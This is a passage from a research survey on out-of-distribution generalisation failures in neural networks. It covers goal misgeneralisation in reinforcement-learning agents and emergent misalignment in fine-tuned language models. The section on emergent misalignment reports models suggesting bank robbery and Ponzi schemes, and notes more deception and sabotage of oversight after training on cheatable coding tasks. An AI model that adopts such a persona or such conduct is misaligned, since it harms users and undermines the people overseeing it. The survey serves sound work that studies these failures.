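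Simplicity bias does not easily explain the results from the bracket models. Weight decay, which should favour simpler solutions, made the counting rule more common in models with one or three layers but the nesting rule more common in models with two. Which rule is simpler for a transformer may therefore depend on its depth.

A model can learn different rules when its training data lacks the cases that would distinguish them. Adding examples of the OOD task can settle which rule it learns, but Qin and colleagues' results show that other data can too. Sentences that the model only copied were enough to change how it formed questions.

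It is less clear how much chance matters in very large models. Most of these experiments used small networks, often on tasks designed so that two rules would fit the data equally well. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less at larger scale, but still to have some effect. Testing this directly would mean training the same large model from scratch many times, which is impractical because even one run is so expensive.

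## Systems that stay capable but pursue the wrong goal

Two goals can fit the training data of a system that learns to act, just as two rules fit the training data in the bracket task. In goal misgeneralisation, such a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it earns more reward. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may stop doing anything sensible, for example by getting stuck against a wall, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability. An agent with a misgeneralised goal still avoids obstacles and navigates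 well, but it goes to the wrong place. Its reward can be just as low, so the reward alone does not show which failure has occurred.

Their formal test compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for a goal, or that it follows fixed responses without one. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, one policy reliably walked to the place where the goal had been during training. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers had to infer the goal from behaviour in those cases.

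### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, so the reward matches the designers' intention exactly. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

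Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Most of the coins were on the way to the right, so the agent could get them without aiming for them. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues think it beat the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

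Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in testing, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position instead of the share of levels. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout it.

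Exceptions helped the Waterbirds classifiers less, perhaps because a classifier can memorise a few hundred photographs, while an agent trained on a stream of generated levels has to learn a rule that works in all of them.

### Other wrong goals

In an experiment similar to the coin one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. Here, slightly varying the cheese's position during training was not enough to prevent this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

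In another maze, the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data determines whether colour or shape defines the goal, so the preference for colour must come from the learner. Whether this is a failure depends on which one the designers intended.

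A third environment rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent needed keys to earn its reward, so they were not an irrelevant feature like a background. But it learned to pursue them for their own sake, perhaps because picking them up gave it more frequent signs of progress.

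A single agent can also contain two different wrong goals. These agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest values to positions just before the end wall. The researchers made this wall permeable to see whether the actor would stop there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right even past the wall that the critic valued reaching.

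### Levine's open problem

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks for a theorem about a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play, with the coin at the right-hand end in all but a fraction ε of the training episodes. After training, the network faces a situation where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different moves. The theorem would give the probability, over the random starting weights, that the network moves right, as a function of ε, the number of hidden neurons and the way the input encodes the situation.

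For linear policies the answer is known: the encoding decides, not the starting weights. A small example shows how this can happen. Let d be the number of steps from the agent to the coin, which is negative if the coin is on the left. The input encodes each step as a number s, and the policy moves right if

w · s · d + b > 0.

If ε = 0, the coin is always at least one step to the right in training, and "right" is always the correct move. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution from any starting weights. With b counted among the weights, this solution is

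w = s / (1 + s²) and b = 1 / (1 + s²).

The policy therefore moves left only if the coin is more than 1/s² steps behind it. If s = 1, it turns back for any coin more than one step behind. If s = 0.1, it turns back only for coins more than 100 steps behind, so in a level 50 steps long it always runs right. Both policies trained on the same episodes, and only the units of the input differ.

Levine notes that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks lead to the same answer as the linear case, if training converges as assumed. For finite-width networks, the problem is unsolved for every ε, including zero, even with only two hidden neurons. Researchers can show that an agent misgeneralises, but they cannot yet derive when it will, even for a toy version of the best-known example.

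### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also stay fluent and competent while their apparent aims change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code or on the same kind of insecure code presented as educational material.

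Unlike in the coin example, the training data here are themselves bad. A model that writes insecure code is only doing what it was trained to do, but that does not explain why the bad behaviour spreads beyond insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked one model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

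| Training | Effect on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Insecure code or wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code or correct advice | No broad misalignment |
| Wrong advice, to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that the model can cheat on | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
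| Insecure code, then 200 good examples | Misalignment disappears |

Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The result for models without safety training rules out one simple explanation, that fine-tuning merely wears away a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Measured rates of misalignment vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports 27.7% in its main experiment and warns that such rates depend strongly on the evaluation questions. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

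### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, and fine-tuning strengthens it. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad data, then the ten of those that most strongly controlled misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them behave better.

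*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the idea during training. It identified a small set of directions that existed before any fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing them from the weight updates instead had almost no effect (26.6%). Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

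These experiments are good evidence about what inside the model produces the misalignment, but they do not explain why training on flawed code should activate a malicious character. A second explanation is based on the intention implied by the data. An assistant that gives users dangerous code without telling them seems to wish them harm, while one that writes the same code for a security course does not. This would explain why the educational control gave a different result even though its code was nearly identical. The two explanations are compatible, since the implied intention could determine which character the training strengthens.

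Others look for an explanation in the training process and the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining the effect by treating models like people. It proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalisation, by measuring how similar the training data and the test questions look to the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some support for this approach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in partly the same directions. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether training could fit the narrow data equally well without causing broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

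The question remains open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the explanations come from such different experiments that they cannot be tested against one another. It proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless control.

### Training that selects among policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, propose a mechanism that could produce this sort of failure. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of several policies, so that its probability of giving answer y to prompt x is

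π(y | x) = w₁ · π₁(y | x) + … + w_N · π_N(y | x),

where the weights w add up to 1. Each policy is conditional, meaning that it may behave well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others. Training may then change only the weights. The policies themselves stay as they were, including whatever they do on prompts that training never covers.

Take two policies, Alice and Bob, and two sets of questions, A and B. Alice answers 60% of the A questions correctly and refuses all the B questions. Bob does the reverse. They start with equal weights, and training rewards correct answers to A questions only, so the average reward is 0.6 for Alice and 0 for Bob. In the simplest model of this process, known as the replicator equation, the ratio of their weights after training time t is

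w_Alice / w_Bob = e^((0.6 − 0) · t).

| Training time t | Weight of Alice | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 77% | 46% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 57% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 0.1% |

Accuracy on B falls almost to zero, although training never used a B question and neither policy has lost any ability. (The replicator equation describes a variant called natural gradient ascent. Ordinary gradient ascent favours the same policy but takes longer.)

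Barzdukas and colleagues built such a model from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 transcripts in which "Alice" and "Bob" answered multiple-choice questions. The questions came in two types, A and B, which differed only in a label at the start. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to 0%, averaged over five seeds. After this training, the model almost always introduced itself as Alice. Training on B questions instead selected Bob and made the model refuse A questions.

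Accuracy on A did not double as in the table, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small differences between the starting weights. In preliminary runs where they sampled answers at random, accuracy on A rose from 30% to 60%. The basic pattern also held in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when A and B were two sets of questions without labels.

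A larger version had twenty policies, each answering three of six kinds of question. Training on three kinds selected the one policy that answered exactly those, and accuracy on the others fell to zero. In another version, each policy answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model to the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero, so regular training on recent tasks did not prevent failure on the next ones.

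Two policies can also earn the same reward, as "move right" and "go to the coin" do in training. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, when ordinary gradient ascent trains a mixture of policies, the larger of the two starting weights keeps growing relative to the other, as long as some third policy earns less. If a CoinRun agent were such a mixture, a small initial preference for moving right would grow, even though the reward does not favour it.

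Nobody has shown that CoinRun agents or ordinary language models work this way. Barzdukas and colleagues caution that their constructions are artificial and probably do not closely resemble natural failures. They trained the policies into the model, named them and, in most experiments, marked each kind of question with an explicit label. Their results show that training can succeed while generalisation fails in this way, but not that this is common.

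Some findings about emergent misalignment do fit the idea that fine-tuning only changes which character a model expresses. This would help explain why 200 good examples can reverse the change. In the steering experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a direction for honesty taken from the model before its misaligned fine-tuning still made it more honest afterwards, which suggests that fine-tuning had left that part of the representation intact. But steering only reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so it did not fully restore the original character.

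### Whether this is a spurious feature under another name

In CoinRun, the coin's position correlates with the reward during training, much as the background correlates with the type of bird in the photographs. Breaking this correlation in some training levels largely fixes the failure. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to classifiers that use unreliable features. On this view, an agent's "goal" is only the feature its behaviour tracks, so a classifier that sorts birds by background also has the "wrong goal".

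The argument that goal misgeneralisation needs a separate explanation rests partly on its consequences. A classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes, while an agent that pursues the wrong goal can use all its skills to bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, which risks only accidents. But different consequences do not require a different cause, and in CoinRun the cause seems to be the same as in the classifier.

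The keys are harder to describe as a spurious feature, since collecting them does help to open chests. The number of keys worth having changed in testing. Emergent misalignment fits the description even less well. Its training data contain no feature that researchers could decorrelate from the right answer, because the answers themselves are wrong. Insecure code and malice arguably go together in the pretraining text, but that correlation lies outside the fine-tuning data, and its effect depends on the features and characters the model has already learned.

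### Which explanations fit

A misleading correlation explains the CoinRun failure best. Missing coverage would also explain why adding levels with the coin elsewhere helps, because those levels cover new positions as well as breaking the correlation. But training with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make agents find coins in the other four fifths, which training never covered. The evidence from the cheese maze is less clear, because the agent there needed much more variation. Coverage explains little about emergent misalignment, because good examples can reverse the misalignment even if they have nothing to do with alignment.

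Simplicity bias probably explains why the agents preferred the wrong goal when both fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, but they did not measure ease of learning independently. In the linear example, the size of the weights is such a measure, but which policy is simpler depends on the units of the input. Simplicity may also contribute to emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, perhaps because a model that behaves badly in only one subject also has to represent that exception.

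Architecture does not prevent these agents from learning the right goal, because the same kind of network learned to go for the coin when the coin's position varied. Chance matters little in these experiments, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goals with several random seeds. Chance might matter more when the data and the encoding favour neither goal, as a solution to Levine's problem would show.

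## General explanations and the cases they leave out

None of the five explanations fits all seven kinds of failure. In the table below, "strong" means that an explanation accounts for most of the experimental results, and "none" means that the failure occurs even when the explanation's proposed cause is absent.

| Failure | Misleading correlation | Simplicity bias | Missing coverage | Architecture | Chance |
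|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image backgrounds | Strong | Partial | Weak | None | Weak |
| Feature contamination | None | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| Inputs outside the training range | None | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Longer inputs | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Reversing and chaining facts | None | Partial | Strong for reversing, weak for chaining | Partial for reversing, strong for chaining | Weak |
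| Runs that disagree on new data | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Wrong goals | Strong for the coin, none for emergent misalignment | Partial | Partial | None | Weak |

Architecture comes closest to a general explanation, but it does not explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, since the same network does well when trained on balanced data. Missing coverage is the only explanation that applies at least partly to every case, but this is less informative than it seems, because out-of-distribution inputs are nearly always ones that the training data did not cover.

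The table doesn't show whether a single explanation is possible. Researchers designed many of these experiments to isolate one cause, so it is unsurprising that the main cause differs between rows. The five explanations could also all follow from a deeper principle, for which there are several candidates.

### Invariance across environments

One proposal is that a learner should rely only on relationships that stay the same across environments, such as different hospitals or camera locations. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The method trains the network to learn a representation for which the same last layer is optimal in every training environment.

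Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs from one country and 70% of those from another. The best prediction from the background alone would have 95% confidence in the first country and 70% in the second, so no single last layer that uses only the background is optimal in both. If the network represents the bird itself, the same last layer can be optimal in both countries.

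Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that a network makes no errors in the test environments if it makes none in the training environments and its representations of each class have the same distribution in all training and test environments. This is because the last layer then receives only representations that it already classifies correctly. The result shows why such invariance is attractive, but training can enforce it only across the training environments.

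To find out what goes wrong in practice, Galstyan and colleagues divide the test error into four parts:

- the error in the training environments
- the extra error that remains even with a new last layer fitted to the test environments
- the extra error from having to use one last layer for both training and test environments
- the extra error of the last layer that the network actually learned.

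A lack of invariance can mean quite different faults. The Waterbirds failure lies mostly in how the last layer uses the learned features, since replacing that layer largely repairs it. Severe feature contamination is a fault in the features themselves, because neurons that have stopped firing provide no information that a new last layer could use.

The results also varied by dataset. In one dataset, each environment had its own colours for the handwritten digits. Most methods made the representations invariant across the training environments but not the new ones, where their error was usually above 80%. One method achieved invariance in the new environments too when its penalty was strong enough, and its error there fell to 9%, the same as in training.

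On the tissue images of Camelyon17, invariance did not help. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the network's representations of images from new hospitals often became less useful for detecting tumours. The representations of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet clearly differed between hospitals, yet with a new last layer, the network's error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch.

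Galstyan and colleagues conclude that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The Camelyon17 comparison supports the claim that they are not necessary, but it does not show that invariance caused the higher error, because the two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining.

Explanations based on invariance work least well for cases like y = x². Suppose we treat the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 as two environments. A ReLU network can fit the curve almost perfectly in both, so it nearly meets IRM's condition, yet it still continues in a straight line outside them. Knowing that the same rule holds everywhere is not enough to identify the rule.

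### Rules that use few features

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues is about rules that ignore most of the input. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Let f be the correct rule and h the learned one, both k-sparse. The number of training examples needed is

m = Õ((d + k log n) / ε),

where d is the largest VC dimension of the candidate rules on any k features, and Õ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all m examples then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds for any test distribution in which the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change arbitrarily.

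Whether f and h disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, so if those features have the same distribution in the test data as in training, f and h disagree exactly as often in both. The k log n term arises because we don't know in advance which features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and allowing all of these raises the VC dimension from d to at most 4d + 10k ln n. Increasing the number of features, n, from a thousand to a million only doubles the second term.

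The red pixel data, which sixteen rules fit, show how much the condition matters. With k = 1, only the correct rule, a, is allowed. With k = 2, "a AND NOT p", "a OR p" and "a XOR p" are allowed as well. These three rules use the pixel p, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them once the pixel changes colour. For the guarantee to cover them, the training and test data must agree on more than the features that the correct rule uses.

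Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space. This suits images better because their useful information is spread over many pixels. If no rule is perfect, the test error is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest possible training error and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves.

The theorem assumes a sparse rule, but training often finds one that uses more features than it needs. The Waterbirds networks use the background, and in the theory of feature contamination, a ReLU network learns background features that a linear network does not. The theorem correctly gives no guarantee in these cases, but it does not explain why the networks use the extra features.

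Sparsity also does not help when the necessary features change. The function x² depends on a single feature, so no rule for it could be much sparser, but that feature's distribution is different outside the training range. Parity depends on every bit, so it is not sparse.

### Simplicity as a general principle

Sparsity is one kind of simplicity. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues more generally that a model should be able to represent almost any function but be biased towards simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. An example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted with heavier penalties on the higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a line, but it can still learn a complicated curve when the data require one.

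Long-established theory supports this. For an error between 0 and 1, Wilson gives the bound

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the learned function, given the architecture. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. With a million training examples and δ = 5%, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits has a true error at most 19 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits, the gap is at most 6 points.

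But the "true error" here is the error on the training distribution. The rules "a" and "a XOR p" have programs of nearly the same length, so they have nearly the same guarantee, and both meet it as long as the pixel stays red. The principle can explain OOD success only if we also assume that the correct rule is simple in the same sense as the rules the network tends to learn.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where this assumption fails. They replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

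For ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started as ReLU came to resemble GELU, a smooth variant already in common use. But when the networks had to predict the class as a number, such as the value of a digit, the learned activation functions were clearly better, and the networks computed more complex functions.

The researchers found a similar advantage on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees on these datasets, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.

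These results show that a preference for simple functions can be wrong for a task even without a shift in the data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, networks with the same measured complexity had different accuracies depending on their activation functions, so some property of the learned function other than complexity must matter too.

Another difficulty is the choice of simplicity measure. Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which is how briefly something can be described to a learner that can use all the information it already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner with a copy of the play needs only a short instruction to find it.

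Ebtekar and colleagues apply this idea to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. They prove that another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but they see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

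The reversal curse is hard to reconcile with this. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some pairs appeared in both directions and others in only one. The shortest description of such data would probably store each pair once, with a rule that one relation is the inverse of the other. An ideal learner should use that rule to reverse the remaining pairs, but the transformer did no better than chance. Universal induction shows how far the network falls short of the ideal, but explaining why requires a theory of the network.

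### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory measures simplicity by the geometry of the loss. Different settings of the weights often compute the same function, and some functions have many more such settings than others. The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

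ε^λ,

apart from logarithmic factors. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², this region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁² and w₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, the region is a strip with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. Redundant weights therefore lower λ.

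The theory treats training as Bayesian updating, in which the data change the probability of each setting of the weights. With enough data, solutions with a low λ hold most of the probability. This may explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can generalise at all.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low λ need not mean a simple function. His example is a model that uses 15 parameters to fit polynomials, set up so that, by his analysis, the theory favours a more complex polynomial over a simpler one that fits equally well. He concludes that the theory leaves out the learner's prior and the way its parameters map to functions, which determine its inductive bias. He thinks neural networks generalise because far more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complex ones.

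In a reply that Skalse endorsed, Daniel Murfet distinguished between two questions. Singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise, but it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He also gave the theory's formula for the expected error after n examples,

L₀ + (λ + ν) / n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second quantity called the singular fluctuation. The open question is then why these quantities are low for neural networks. Skalse, for his part, agreed that his polynomial model is artificial and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks.

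A more basic problem for explaining OOD failure is that the theory, in its standard form, assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In the table of scores that illustrates the reversal curse, W[b,a] (the score for the reverse fact) does not affect the loss, so λ is the same whether W[b,a] gives the right answer or the wrong one. The theory can identify the weights that training leaves free, but it does not predict what the network will do when its output on a new input depends on those weights.

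### Exactness at inference

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose that a model generalises out of distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data, and that a close approximation is not enough. For example, a ReLU network approximates x² with straight segments. A segment of width h that meets the curve at both ends is wrong by up to h²/4, or 0.01 if h = 0.2. Outside the training range, the error has no upper limit.

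A network that learns a separate representation for each entity can't apply a general rule to an entity it has never seen, because it has no representation for that entity.

The criterion also covers systems made of several parts. An output is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to compute it, but not to those of other parts. Rocha and colleagues argue that one can therefore predict some failures, such as which coordinates will be wrong in a network with a built-in symmetry, by inspecting the architecture before running it.

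In one example, the target is a wave whose frequency changes with distance. A model that recovers the exact rule can be used to show that the training data determine the answer to 56.3% of the questions about distant points. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions.

Inspecting a single neuron can also give the wrong idea of how a network extrapolates. Rocha and colleagues measured GELU networks and found that they diverged on both sides, probably because a network usually contains neurons facing both ways. A single GELU neuron is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, which might suggest that the network would level off on one side.

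The criterion works best for arithmetic, physics and logic, where an exact rule exists, and is much less useful for photographs. Nobody has an exact rule for what a waterbird looks like, so a ResNet trained on the usual Waterbirds images and one trained on balanced images are both approximations. Exactness therefore does not explain why the one trained on balanced images is much more accurate on the worst group.

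### Whether scale and coverage are enough

A more practical view is that larger models trained on more varied data will stop failing in these ways. More varied data does fix many of the failures, and CLIP is probably accurate on sketches largely because its training data included them. On this view, leading models will no longer have the problems found in the small experiments once their training data covers more of the world.

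Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to support this. The benchmark tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

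Progress this fast shows that such tasks are not beyond neural networks. It does not show whether the models generalised to a new kind of task or whether their developers added that kind of task to the training distribution. Developers can train models on similar environments even if they never see the ones in the test, and outsiders cannot check whether they did, just as they cannot check this for long sums.

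On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. New training data presumably cannot explain the 37-point difference, since both tests used the same model. Coverage might still contribute if Astra was trained with those features, but then the standard harness would be a kind of distribution shift.

The type of task may matter as well as the amount of data. Rocha and colleagues note that on ARC-AGI puzzles, systems that write an explicit program tend to do better when a puzzle requires combining steps precisely, while networks that produce the answer directly tend to do better at perceptual matching.

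Training coverage alone does not fully explain OOD generalisation. Several interventions improved OOD results without adding new kinds of input, including discarding images from Waterbirds, sharing weights between transformer layers and changing position encodings. Scale alone also did not fix the reversal curse in models with up to 175 billion parameters. Where developers can anticipate the inputs a system will receive, covering them in training may still be the most reliable remedy, whatever the cause of the failure. However, no finite training set can cover every length of input or every value of x.

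### Predicting OOD accuracy from a single number

A general way to predict out-of-distribution accuracy would be useful even without a general explanation of why networks fail. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that networks' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies are often strongly correlated. If this always held, the network with the best ordinary test score would also be the safest choice for data from a new distribution.

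The trend has clear exceptions. The hundred BERT runs had almost the same ID accuracy but very different scores on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, and elsewhere the trend came partly from pooling different kinds of OOD images. Even accuracy in one new environment may not predict accuracy in another. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy at the two hospitals left out of training, a result they note is similar to Miller and colleagues' findings. With the coloured digits, the correlation between new environments ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the training method.

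Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for better predictors in a network's representations of ID images. The representations of each class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured the cloud's effective dimension D, its effective radius R and its utility Ψ, which is low when the network compresses the cloud inefficiently. For P classes, these determine how many neurons are needed to separate the classes:

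N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

A lower D makes the training classes easier to separate, but among networks with similar in-distribution accuracy, those with a lower D and Ψ did worse on images of new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks have specialised too narrowly in features that suit the training classes.

They tested this on pairs of published ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. In one pair, the newer version had a higher ImageNet accuracy (79.7% against 77.0%) but a lower dimension (9.2 against 11.4). After both received a new last layer for recognising types of car, the newer version scored 40.5%, against 54.0% for the older one. Choosing by the markers identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have done so in only about a third.

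The markers were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons on the two largest vision transformers. Ordinary test accuracy, not the markers, was the best predictor when the classes stayed the same but the images were corrupted. So even among image classifiers, the best single predictor depends on what changes between training and use.

### Whether a mismatch of bias and task explains everything

The main defence of a unified explanation is that all seven failures are cases of a mismatch between the learner's inductive bias and the task. The network tends to learn one of the functions that fit the training data, but the task requires another of them. Teney and colleagues explain several known weaknesses of neural networks this way, including shortcuts and the long delays in grokking.

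The explanation that a network's inductive bias doesn't match the task is true nearly by definition. When several functions fit the training data, whatever made the network favour the wrong one counts as its inductive bias, so every such failure is a mismatch. No experiment could refute this explanation, and no one can use it to predict failures until someone describes the bias without looking at the failure.

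Some explanations have led to successful predictions. Xu and colleagues used their theory to predict that ReLU networks would extrapolate along straight lines. Researchers used C-RASP to predict which formal languages transformers would fail on. Wang and colleagues predicted from their account of where facts are stored that sharing weights between layers would help. Teney and colleagues also chose their domains in advance because they expected a simplicity bias to do harm there, although networks were already known to struggle in those domains.

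Each of these predictions uses a different description of the bias, and the descriptions are not interchangeable. The low-degree measure fails on the 20-bit transformer task, where program length succeeds. Program length does not explain why a Waterbirds classifier uses the background, and the size of the weights is a better measure in that case.

A further problem is that the random seed determines the starting weights and the data order. If these count as part of the inductive bias, the bias differs from run to run, and nobody knows how to predict it from the seed before training.

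A defender of a general explanation could also point out that Newton's second law predicts no motion until someone specifies the forces, yet physicists still regard it as a unifying law. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that a unified theory of OOD failure would need a common quantity that researchers can calculate in the same way for every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) surveys deep learning theory and instead finds partly overlapping programmes, each describing a real mechanism under its own assumptions.

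These cases may share a common quantity, K(x, xₙ) in Domingos's formula, which measures how much training on example xₙ changes the output at x. It connects the straight-line outputs of ReLU networks with the constant outputs of tanh networks. It also explains the reversal curse in the table of scores, because K is zero between a fact and its reverse.

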